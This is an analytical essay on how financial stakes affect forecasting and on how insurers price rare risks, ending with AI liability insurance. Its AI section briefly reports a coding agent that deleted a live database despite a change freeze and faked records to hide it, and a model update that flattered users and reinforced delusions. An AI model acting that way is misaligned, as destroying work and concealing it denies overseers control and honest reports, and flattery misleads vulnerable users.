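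Every student first answered two questions for a flat fee. They then answered two questions of a different kind and earned a bonus if their answer to one of them, picked at random, was correct. The bonus was randomly set at 130 shillings ($1.30) in some sessions and 13,000 shillings ($130) in others. The median student's income was about $120 a month, so the larger bonus was like offering an American about $2,350.

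The students took it seriously, spending 39% longer on each question for the large bonus than for the small one. Their answers hardly improved:

| Problem | Correct with a $1.30 bonus | Correct with a $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | 48% |
| Cancer test and similar, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| The same, in numbers of people, with a diagram | 25% | 32% |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | 14% |
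| The same puzzle, about drinkers' ages in a bar | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. For the two abstract versions, the experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than about four percentage points. For the more familiar versions, it could not rule out gains of 14 to 18 points, so a large bonus may have helped somewhat.

The students also made estimates, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. They first had to say whether the answer was above or below a number that depended on the last digit of their phone number. Raising that number by 10 points raised the average estimate by 4.9 points when the bonus was small and by 5.1 points when it was large.

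Specialists expected the bonuses to improve performance more than they did. Enke and colleagues told 68 people, most of them experimental economists, how well the students had done without a bonus and asked them to predict the results with a small bonus and a large one. On average, the respondents expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

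Extra effort did little to help students who didn't know how to approach the problem. An additional minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Students also had little sense of when they were wrong. They rated their confidence in the card puzzles at 6.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7, but only 14% solved the abstract version across all pay levels. Someone who is sure of an answer has no reason to keep thinking about it, even for a larger bonus.

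The students worked alone for a few minutes and got no feedback, whereas an insurer has months and can hire someone who learned the cancer-test calculation at university. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how money affects one person's reasoning on the spot, but much weaker evidence of how it affects an organisation that can pay for expertise.

### The kinds of task where pay helps

The Nairobi results fit an older review, *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), which compared 74 experiments that paid people nothing, a little or a lot for performing well. The most common finding was that pay had no effect on average performance, though it usually made the results less scattered.

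Pay improved performance on tasks where effort helps, such as remembering items, clerical work and some kinds of judgement and prediction. In experiments on trading, bargaining and choosing between gambles, average behaviour changed little, although people became less generous and less willing to take risks when the money was real. Pay occasionally made performance worse because people abandoned a simple rule that worked and tried to do better. Camerer and Hogarth found no replicated study in which higher pay alone had eliminated irrational behaviour.

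Camerer and Hogarth compare thinking to production in a factory, with effort as the labour and knowledge and skills as the capital. Pay increases effort straight away, but more effort adds little without the knowledge and skills. The actuaries who first priced long-term care insurance lacked capital of this kind, because they were missing claims data that working harder could not have supplied.

Over a longer period, money can also buy knowledge. A bookmaker that loses money on tennis can hire a statistician or buy another firm's probabilities. The experiments in the review were mostly too short to show this, so they probably understate how much a permanent stake improves a firm's judgement, at least when the firm can buy the knowledge it lacks.

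### Paying partisans for correct answers

Pay can also change what people are willing to say. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party tend to report a better economy than their opponents do, even on matters of official record. They may believe it, or they may answer that way to support their party.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias. In 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president, they asked national samples about figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to stop people looking up the answers. Some respondents got $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Prior and colleagues measured bias by subtracting errors that made the respondent's own party look bad from errors that made it look good. Payment cut the bias from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1.

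In 2008 a third group received no money, only a message saying that accurate answers were really important to the researchers:

| Answers in 2008 | Ordinary survey | Appeal for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, in favour of own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Wrong, against own party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |

The appeal reduced the bias about as much as the money did, but it produced almost no additional correct answers because people's mistakes just became less partisan. Even with $2 at stake, nearly two-thirds of the answers were wrong. The samples were fairly small, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

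Respondents who knew a lot about politics were the most biased in the ordinary survey, and they responded most to the appeal and the money. This suggests that many of them could have given a more accurate answer but preferred not to. Less knowledgeable people, who had no more accurate answer to give, hardly changed their answers.

John Bullock and colleagues published similar results in the same year. They also paid some people for admitting that they didn't know, and the gap between the parties shrank sharply. Pay had a smaller effect in a 2021 experiment by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar, narrowing the gap by only a third on topics such as climate change and voter fraud, according to *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026).

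Rholes and Wabitsch extended the method from facts to forecasts, which are closer to an insurer's work. They asked Americans to predict inflation over the next year, once in September 2024 and again in March 2025, after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. Everyone received a second payment a year later. Some got a fixed $4, and others got up to $10, depending on how accurate their forecast was.

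With the fixed payment, the Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% before the election to 11.62% after the inauguration, while the Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. Paying for accuracy reduced the difference between the two parties' forecasts by about 70% and brought the forecasts closer to those of professionals. The paper is preliminary, but the chance of earning a few dollars a year later was evidently enough to make many people abandon a forecast they had given when accuracy was not rewarded.

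A narrower gap does not prove that partisans secretly agree. A respondent who distrusts official statistics but wants the $2 should give the official figure, because that answer pays. The experimental results don't show whether respondents did this or switched to a more sincere answer. Some respondents may also have had no belief until they saw the question, and then guessed in their party's favour when no money depended on the answer. About 30% of the gap in inflation forecasts remained, mostly among people pessimistic about the economy.

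The effect of a reward also depends on what it is for. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, paying people to judge correctly whether political headlines were true improved their accuracy and reduced partisan bias by about 30%. This was mainly because they became more willing to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. Paying people to pick out headlines that their political allies would like made their judgements less accurate. A company that profits from what others believe about a risk has an incentive similar to this second kind of payment.

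### Bank chief executives in the 2008 crisis

No experiment can give someone $100m to lose, but many bank executives had that much at stake before 2008. Fahlenbrach and Stulz examined 95 American banks and other lenders in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2010). At the end of 2006 the median chief executive held $35.6m of shares and options in the firm, about eight times annual pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held just over $1bn, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $912m.

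Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested whether large stakes made bank chief executives more careful by comparing their banks' returns from July 2007 to the end of 2008. They found no sign that banks did better when their chief executives had more at stake, and some evidence that they did worse. They measured each executive's stake by the dollars gained or lost when the share price moved 1%. Banks whose chief executives had a stake one standard deviation larger had returns 9.6 percentage points lower, after allowing for factors such as the bank's size. But when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank's shares, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that large stakes failed to help than that they did harm.

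Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no evidence that the chief executives sold their shares before or during the crisis, although they were free to sell or exercise much of their holdings of shares and options. They lost enormous sums as a result, and AIG's managers also lost deferred pay. These losses are hard to reconcile with the idea that they saw a disaster coming and carried on for the sake of their bonuses. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses did no worse than others once Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for other differences.

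There are two reasons for caution. Executives had already received a lot of cash from bonuses and share sales in earlier years, so few of them faced ruin. Shareholders also may not bear the whole loss when a bank fails, because part of it may fall on deposit insurers or taxpayers. An executive whose interests match the shareholders' can therefore rationally accept a risk that is bad for everyone else.

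Executives also partly choose how much they have at stake. One who believes in the bank's strategy will keep more shares than one who has doubts. Large holdings may therefore be a sign of optimism, which would explain why they went with worse results even if they did not cause them.

### Mortgage managers and their own homes

Looking at what people did with their own money outside work makes it easier to separate their beliefs from the influence of their bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied the home purchases and sales of middle managers who created, bought and sold mortgage securities. They took names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced each person's transactions through public records.

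They compared these managers with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing. The first was share analysts who covered other industries and would also have received large bonuses in the boom. The second was lawyers who did not specialise in property.

House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30% by 2011. A manager who foresaw the fall could have sold before it. But moving house is expensive and the date of a crash is hard to guess, so Cheng and colleagues also used an easier test. Someone who merely suspected a bubble could have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one between 2004 and 2006.

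The managers failed both tests. They increased their exposure to housing during the boom, mostly by buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. The increase was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the comparison groups, and managers at firms whose shares later did badly had especially poor results.

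The purchases were risky for the buyers. Someone who puts down $200,000 on a $1m house and borrows the rest loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 20%. In 2007–2009 the managers sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

This is some of the best evidence that people in the mortgage business believed what they were selling, but it has gaps. The managers weren't subprime borrowers, so their own purchases don't show what they thought of subprime loans. They could also have protected themselves by betting against housing shares, and property records would not show those bets. People also buy expensive homes to enjoy them or to impress others, but the comparison groups had those motives too and bought less aggressively.

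### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters show that people can be well calibrated without a financial stake. In the 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler compared rain forecasts by salaried forecasters at the US National Weather Service with the actual weather. When the forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained close to 30% of the time, and the match was similarly good for most other probabilities.

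National Weather Service forecasters got frequent and unambiguous feedback. Someone who forecasts rain every day gets 365 results a year, each within about a day, and the service had long scored its forecasts. Glenn Brier, who published the Brier score in 1950, worked for its predecessor, the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters also had good physical models and decades of records, the kind of capital that the Nairobi students lacked.

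Commercial forecasters have more money at stake, but their forecasts have not always been better calibrated. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim found that when the Weather Channel, an American television company, gave a 20% chance of rain, it often rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers who get wet after a forecast of 5% are likely to complain, while those who carry an umbrella for nothing seldom do. The company had a stake in keeping its viewers, and exaggerating small chances of rain helped it do so.

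### Effort, candour and who takes part

Across these studies, money made people try harder and more willing to give an answer they would rather not give. It did little to help people who lacked the right method or misunderstood how house prices behave.

Stakes can also affect accuracy by changing who takes part. Most experiments can't show this, because the researchers decide who answers and count every answer equally. In a market, people can stay out if they know nothing and bet heavily if they know a lot. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, choosing people with strong records made a large difference.

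But people who put themselves forward do not necessarily have good records. Almost all the Nairobi students were confident about the card puzzle, so if they had bet on their answers, most of the money would have been on wrong ones. The mortgage managers who bought second homes in 2005 were also staking more than their neighbours because they were more optimistic. Losses eventually remove such people from a market, or at least shrink their bets. A football bettor with a bad method may run out of money within a season, whereas the mortgage managers saw prices rise for years before any result counted against them.

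## Nuclear accidents, terrorism and cyberattacks: insurers facing risks without a loss history

Insurers sometimes have to judge a risk before any losses have shown whether their judgement is sound, as the mortgage managers did during the housing boom. When commercial nuclear power began in the 1950s, actuaries had no past accidents from which to calculate a premium. Insurers facing such a risk can limit how much they will pay, share the cover among many companies, exclude the risk from their policies or ask the government to take it on. They may do any of these because they believe the risk is large, because they know too little to set a price, or because a big claim would use up their capital.

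### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 the insurance researcher Baruch Berliner listed nine conditions that make a risk insurable. Losses should happen by chance, and often enough for an insurer to estimate how common they are. The average claim should be moderate, and the largest possible one should not ruin the insurer. Customers should not know much more about the risk than the insurer does, or take less care once they have cover. The premium has to be acceptable to both the insurer and the customer, and the cover has to be large enough to be worth buying. The law and public policy have to allow the insurance.

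Car insurance meets these conditions easily. Nuclear accidents are very rare and could be enormous. Terrorist attacks aren't random, because attackers choose their targets and can switch to less protected ones. Cyberattacks are common, but one attack can hit thousands of companies through software they share, which creates accumulation risk.

### Nuclear power

American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Insurers pooled their money, but in 1957 they would cover only $60m of damage to the public per accident. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, which provided another $500m of government cover and capped a plant owner's liability at the combined $560m.

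Congress later replaced the government's share with a charge on the whole industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current limits:

| Damage to the public from one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500m | Private insurers, through a single pool |
| Next $15bn | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158m per reactor |
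| Up to about $750m more | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Anything above that | Nobody, unless Congress decides otherwise |

If an accident caused $3bn of damage, the pool would pay $500m and the owners would pay the other $2.5bn, or about $26m per reactor. The owners' payments are called retrospective premiums because they are paid only after an accident. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

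The pool's prices offer an unusual chance to compare insurers' judgement with the government's. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, calculated the accident risk that the premiums implied. Insurers charged $1,625 a year for each $1m of cover between $21m and $40m. About 42% of that went on expenses, which left $942.50 for claims, or enough to pay $1m once in 1,061 years. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, applied the method to every layer of cover:

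| Layer of cover | Yearly premium per $1m | Implied yearly chance of a claim reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| First $1m | $32,500 | 1 in 53 |
| $6m to $10m | $6,500 | 1 in 265 |
| $21m to $40m | $1,625 | 1 in 1,061 |
| $41m to $95m | $1,000 | 1 in 1,724 |

The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was far more optimistic. It implied that an accident causing $25m of damage to the public would happen once in 33,000 years of running a reactor. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and its owners' insurers settled the main claims for $25m. American reactors had by then run for about 500 years in total, so the chance of such an accident was 1.5% on the government's figure and 38% on the insurers'. The accident is strong evidence that the government underestimated the risk, though a single accident can't show that the insurers' figure was right.

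The premiums still reflected more than the insurers' estimates of probability. The pool's general manager said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1m of cover, so the price of the top layer may have been a minimum charge. If the prices included a risk load, the insurers' estimates were lower than the table implies. However, an insurer that trusted the government's study would have expected to pay about $30 a year in claims on cover that sold for $1,625. Members of the pool could have offered more cover at those rates, and Wood found no sign that anyone was preventing them from doing so.

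Lack of capital doesn't explain this reluctance very well. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) calculated in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* that if the pools had paid out in full for one accident in 1980, including damage to the plant, American insurers would have lost $230m after reinsurance. That was about 4% of the yearly profits of the companies they examined. Most of these companies' annual reports barely mentioned Three Mile Island, and often discussed individual hurricanes in more detail. The insurers could therefore have afforded to sell more cover, and probably held back because they doubted the official figures or did not trust any estimate.

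Their refusal to cover the worst accidents is weaker evidence of how likely they thought such accidents were. Wood put the damage from the most severe accident in the government's study, including deaths and illness, at $23bn, which was about four years of the same companies' profits. They could not have insured it even if they had agreed that it was a one-in-a-billion event.

Over the long run, the insurers' prices also seem to have overstated the risk. From 1981 premiums, Chernick and colleagues inferred that an accident causing a large claim would happen once in every 200 to 500 years of reactor operation. The United States has had at least 70 reactors operating ever since, for a combined total of more than 3,000 years. The implied rate would mean between six and 16 such accidents, but no American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. Risk load presumably explains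 part of the gap, and improvements in plant safety may explain another part.

Insurers may have helped to make nuclear plants safer. The insurance pool American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each site and can add a surcharge for poor results. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that the inspection ratings correlate with the government regulator's assessments and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. This is good evidence that the inspectors can tell a safe plant from a less safe one, but weaker evidence that they made plants safer, since the plants also had to satisfy the regulator.

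Trout's better evidence concerns the mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves. The insurer requires its members, the electricity companies, to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs (Trout 2024, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). Members of a mutual pay one another's claims, so they have a reason to press for safety at one another's plants.

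The retrospective premiums give owners a similar reason, because an accident anywhere can cost them up to $158m for each reactor they own. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) modelled owners' decisions and found that raising these premiums would lead them to install safety systems sooner.

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act regard its liability cap as a subsidy because victims or taxpayers bear any damage above $16bn. Without the cap, owners would have to buy more cover or risk bankruptcy. The cap also removes the demand for private cover above that level, so no insurer has to price the worst accidents. Wood argued that Congress set the cap on the assumption that insurers were too cautious, and that Three Mile Island undermined this assumption.

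Trout's 2024 paper replies that even without a cap, owners could not pay damages beyond their assets. If the cap is well above the owner's assets and insurance is compulsory, more money is at stake than without the Act. This is a good answer to the claim that the cap makes owners careless, at least for owners worth less than the cap, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the missing price. Private insurers have never covered more than a small part of the possible damage, and after inflation the pool's limit is not much higher than in 1957.

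### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism under standard commercial policies, usually at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September caused about $80bn of damage. Insurers' share was $32.5bn, then the largest loss in the history of insurance.

Even one attack on that scale per century would cost insurers an average of $325m a year. Insurers had apparently given the cover away without trying to estimate the risk.

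Insurers then overcorrected. The price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold, and most states soon let insurers exclude terrorism altogether. Some of the increase corrected a price that had been far too low. But insurers also raised premiums and reduced cover for risks unrelated to terrorism, even though those risks had not increased. Those changes must have come from the loss of capital, as with reinsurance prices after a hurricane.

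Banks often won't finance a building that has no terrorism cover, so Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act at the end of 2002. Insurers must offer the cover, though customers need not buy it, and the Treasury shares the losses from any attack that it certifies as terrorism. Under the current rules, the Treasury pays only if an attack costs insurers more than $200m in total. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums on the relevant kinds of policy, and the Treasury then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1bn of such premiums and $700m of claims would pay $300m, and the Treasury would pay $400m. The scheme stops paying when total losses reach $100bn.

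Congress meant the federal terrorism insurance scheme to last three years, while insurers gathered data and capital (Congressional Research Service, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*). It has renewed the scheme four times. During a brief lapse in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The scheme expires at the end of 2027. The House and the Senate have passed different bills to extend it to 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

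The Treasury has never had to pay. As with Californian earthquakes, a quiet record is weak evidence that insurers exaggerated the danger. Even if the chance of a major attack were 5% a year, there would be a 29% chance of 24 years in a row without one. Governments may also have reduced the risk by spending heavily on security, and they have intelligence about the threat that insurers never see. Underwriters now use models of terrorism risk but consider them very uncertain.

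It therefore seems that insurers still refuse to cover terrorism without government help mostly because they know too little about the risk and have limited capital. The government's own estimate of the risk is no easier to find, because the Treasury charges insurers no upfront premium for its share.

### Cyberattacks

Insurers have sold specific policies against hacking and data loss for years, but many older kinds of policy neither explicitly included nor excluded such losses. A factory's property policy might have to pay when malicious software stopped its machines, although the underwriter had considered only fires and floods. Insurers call this unintended exposure "silent cyber". It resembles the terrorism cover that insurers provided for free before 2001 and the asbestos claims on old liability policies at Lloyd's.

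In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and cost insurers about $3bn. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4bn under its property policies. Many of its insurers refused to pay, because Western governments blamed the Russian military for the attack and the policies excluded acts of war. Courts in New Jersey twice ruled for Merck, finding that the exclusion did not cover such an attack, and the parties settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez settled a similar dispute in 2022.

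Lloyd's began requiring its syndicates to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses, and later required them to exclude the most damaging cyberattacks by governments. These clauses reduce insurers' exposure but reveal little about how likely insurers think such an attack is. It is also unclear whether the government would cover the excluded losses. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, questions whether the American terrorism insurance scheme, which Congress designed for physical attacks, could realistically cover catastrophic cyberterrorism.

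Trout's 2025 paper argues that insurers have priced cyber risk fairly well. Its main evidence is the loss ratio, or claims as a percentage of premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, the ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4%. But this is a poor test of whether insurers had allowed for NotPetya, because Merck's claim alone was nearly half of the insured loss, and it fell on property policies, whose premiums had probably included nothing for it.

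Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 as criminals used ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, more often. Insurers raised premiums quickly, and many would cover only companies that protected their accounts with more than a password. Loss ratios then returned to about their earlier level. Trout blames the surge on the pandemic, which moved office staff onto poorly protected home connections. He counts the surge as a failure to foresee the effects of a pandemic.

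Life insurers had planned for epidemics and coped fairly well in 2020, but many insurers of business interruption made the same kind of mistake. They had not expected long lockdowns, and some who believed their policies excluded pandemics found in court that they did not. Trout concludes that insurers price a risk competently once they have recognised it, even if they are unsure how large it is. The distinction between recognised and unrecognised risks fits these cases, but it is easier to draw afterwards. AIG knew that mortgage bonds could default and still badly misjudged the risk.

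Cyber insurers seem to correct their prices faster than insurers of long-tail liability, because most policies last a year and most claims arrive soon after the loss. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and cost insurers between $400m and $1.5bn. According to early reports, premiums did not rise much afterwards, which suggests insurers had allowed for losses of that size.

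Better loss ratios do not show that insurers' estimates for individual customers improved. Insurers still rely heavily on crude indicators such as a company's size and industry. The better ratios may also reflect stricter terms, since many policies exclude the most catastrophic events or limit payouts for them.

Claims data are least informative about the largest losses. A 2019 estimate put insured losses from an extreme cyberattack on the United States at $23.8bn, and a 2023 estimate put the loss expected once in 250 years at $30bn. The two figures are close, but both are about ten times the cost of NotPetya, so neither has been tested against claims.

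## Insurance for AI failures: exclusions, new policies and proposed catastrophe bonds

Insurers of AI failures have very few claims to learn from, whereas cyber insurers at least have several years of ordinary ones. The insured AI systems may also change several times during a one-year policy. Some large insurers have responded by removing AI from their standard policies, while a few specialists sell small amounts of dedicated cover.

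### Losses that old policies may already cover

Most AI losses so far have been modest. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. More serious claims have begun to arrive. In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had caused psychosis or encouraged suicide.

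The same failure can fall under several kinds of policy. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, give the example of a legal citation made up by AI, which might count as a lawyer's professional negligence. A faked video of a chief executive ordering a payment might count as crime or as a cyberattack. Most of these policies do not mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they did not consider when setting the premium. Insurers call this "silent AI", after "silent cyber", the unstated cover that left property insurers facing claims for the NotPetya cyberattack.

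Trout, Koyejo and colleagues' *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is the fullest account of the market. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and the other contributors include employees of insurers, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of them would gain from a larger market, which is a reason to be cautious about the paper's optimism.

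Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) was in silent cover. That figure can only be rough, because they report that many insurers don't ask customers about AI and have no data on it. They worry that underwriters are complacent, because nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five in another survey reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But the two groups were asked different questions, and a company can manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature system for governing agents.

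### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers use. Since January 2026, its new forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, the basic cover businesses buy against injuring people or damaging property. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

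The wording is broad enough to include any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, from a program that drafts emails to an agent that moves money. It also excludes losses "arising out of" generative AI. Suppose an engineer uses a chatbot to draft a maintenance manual, checks the draft and approves it, and a worker who follows the manual loses a finger. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, and the engineer's employer that it arose out of a human decision.

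The new forms are optional, so the approvals do not show how many policies contain an exclusion. The approvals are even weaker evidence of how dangerous insurers think AI is. An insurer that excludes a risk also no longer loses money if its estimate of that risk is wrong. The head of AI insurance at the reinsurer Munich Re expects the exclusions to create "repurchase demand" from companies wanting to buy back lost cover. Some insurers may therefore want to remove AI from general policies so that they can charge for it separately.

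### What the specialist policies cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 ways in which AI can cause a loss with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that the specialists emphasise different risks:

| Seller | Main emphasis in its public materials |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | AI models that perform worse than promised, or get worse over time |
| Armilla | Invented answers and wider liability for AI errors |
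| Tokio Marine Kiln, CFC | Intellectual property claims and technology errors |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks |

Munich Re has sold insurance for AI failures since 2018. Armilla launched its policy in April 2025, backed by Lloyd's insurers, and AIUC, which had been operating in secret, announced itself three months later. Testudo also specializes in AI insurance.

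Three people classified each combination of risk and product, working mainly from product pages and press releases. If a seller's website mentioned invented answers, they counted that risk as covered. Leung and colleagues describe their count of covered risks as an upper limit, because the contract may cover less than the advertisement suggests. Few of these policies have faced a large public claim that would show what they actually cover.

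Standalone AI policies pay at most about $50m, and additions to existing policies often pay less. According to Trout and colleagues, the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. They think total cover for one company could reach billions of dollars by 2030, but only if insurers share data on incidents, agree on wording and pay for research into the worst cases. Cyber insurers were slow to share their data because each hoped to profit from data its competitors lacked.

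The wording matters even for small claims because many policies limit the payout for each event. Suppose a policy pays up to $5m per event and $50m in total, and an AI adviser gives the same bad advice to 20 clients, who lose $1m each. The insurer pays $5m if the advice counts as one event and $20m if it counts as 20. After the attacks of September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should state in advance what makes several errors a single loss, for example that they came from the same faulty data.

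### Why insurers hold back

Insurers have little loss data, and it goes out of date quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an AI agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months, so last year's claims involve weaker systems doing simpler work. Trout and colleagues propose testing each customer's system and using the results in place of past claims. Tests can probably show which of two customer-service agents makes more mistakes, but they are much less likely to show the chance of a rare disaster, because a system may pass thousands of tests without meeting the situation that causes one.

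Trout and colleagues are encouraged by nuclear insurers, who they say estimated the risk of accidents with "remarkable accuracy" in the 1970s despite having very little data. Before Three Mile Island, those insurers' estimates were more accurate than the government's. But the premiums their successors charged in 1981 implied at least six more serious accidents by now, and there have been none.

AI systems are also opaque. An insurer that receives a claim must work out whether the fault lay in the underlying model, the software around it or the customer's instructions, and the developer may be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Without detailed logs, the insurer has little more than the customer's account of what happened.

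Insurers worry most about accumulation risk, the chance that one fault causes many claims at once, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $10m, and every customer has a 1% chance of a full claim each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100m. But if 270 of the customers rely on the same model and a fault in it makes them all claim, the insurer owes $2.7bn. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a mistake by a model provider. Leung and colleagues regard this concentration as the only truly new insurance problem that AI has created. They think better controls should come before cover for attacks that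 trick a system into revealing private data. Insurers have long refused to cover deliberate deception, such as exaggerating what a product's AI can do.

A fault spread this way in 2025, when OpenAI changed one of its models to be more agreeable, found that it was flattering users and reinforcing their delusions, and reversed the change about a week later. Developers limit the damage by correcting mistakes quickly, and most companies that build on one provider's model keep another's in reserve. A reserve model helps if the first one stops working, but it does not undo the harm to customers who have already followed bad advice.

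Rapid replacement also makes a defect less likely to go unnoticed for decades, as the danger of asbestos did. Legal risk is harder to contain, because one appeal court's decision could make thousands of companies liable for their AI systems at once, much as the 1981 American ruling multiplied the number of policies that had to cover asbestos claims.

For now, insurers control accumulation risk by setting low limits and excluding failures that begin with the model provider. These exclusions may be hard to enforce. To prove that the model itself was at fault, an insurer might have to rerun the customer's request on the model alone and check the customer's instructions and data. If the customer kept no records, the exclusion will probably lead to a lawsuit. Even when an exclusion works, it removes coverage for the losses that most need insurance, because they could strike many companies at once.

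### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It disclosed that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company told investors in the same filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

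Two other disclosures concern more ordinary losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit. The filing also revealed that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5bn copyright settlement, which was 30 times the limit on the largest specialist AI policies.

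The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called Anthropic's warning about AI catastrophe risk "a signal", according to Sellers' *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (2026). The warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because a company preparing to sell shares lists almost everything that might go wrong. Investors can sue if it leaves out a serious danger, and it does not have to say how likely each one is. The warning is better evidence of how much insurance Anthropic can buy, since the company has presumably discussed cover with brokers and insurers and has no obvious reason to understate the amount available to it.

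An insurer that lacks capacity could share the risk with others, but one that lacks expertise does not know what to charge for even a small part of it.

### How much private insurers could absorb

Trout and colleagues use the insurance industry's definition of a catastrophe, a rare event that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They expect that an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. As a rule of thumb, they call anything above $50bn "societal-scale" and consider it almost impossible for private companies to insure. Their examples include the collapse of critical infrastructure and a biological attack with mass casualties.

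The $50bn line is a judgement rather than a calculated figure. It is consistent with the September 2001 attacks, which cost insurers $32.5bn and drove many of them out of terrorism cover. A shortage of money can't be the only reason for the line, since reinsurers had about $735bn of capital in 2025. But that capital also has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and their other risks, and reinsurers are unlikely to commit much of it to a risk that nobody can price.

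Trout and colleagues expect governments to provide most of the cover above that line. They suggest that private insurers take the first losses and that AI developers form a mutual to insure one another, as nuclear plant owners have done. They accept that nobody can insure against human extinction, but argue that insuring smaller disasters with similar causes might still make extinction less likely, because insurers would have a reason to study those causes and press for precautions.

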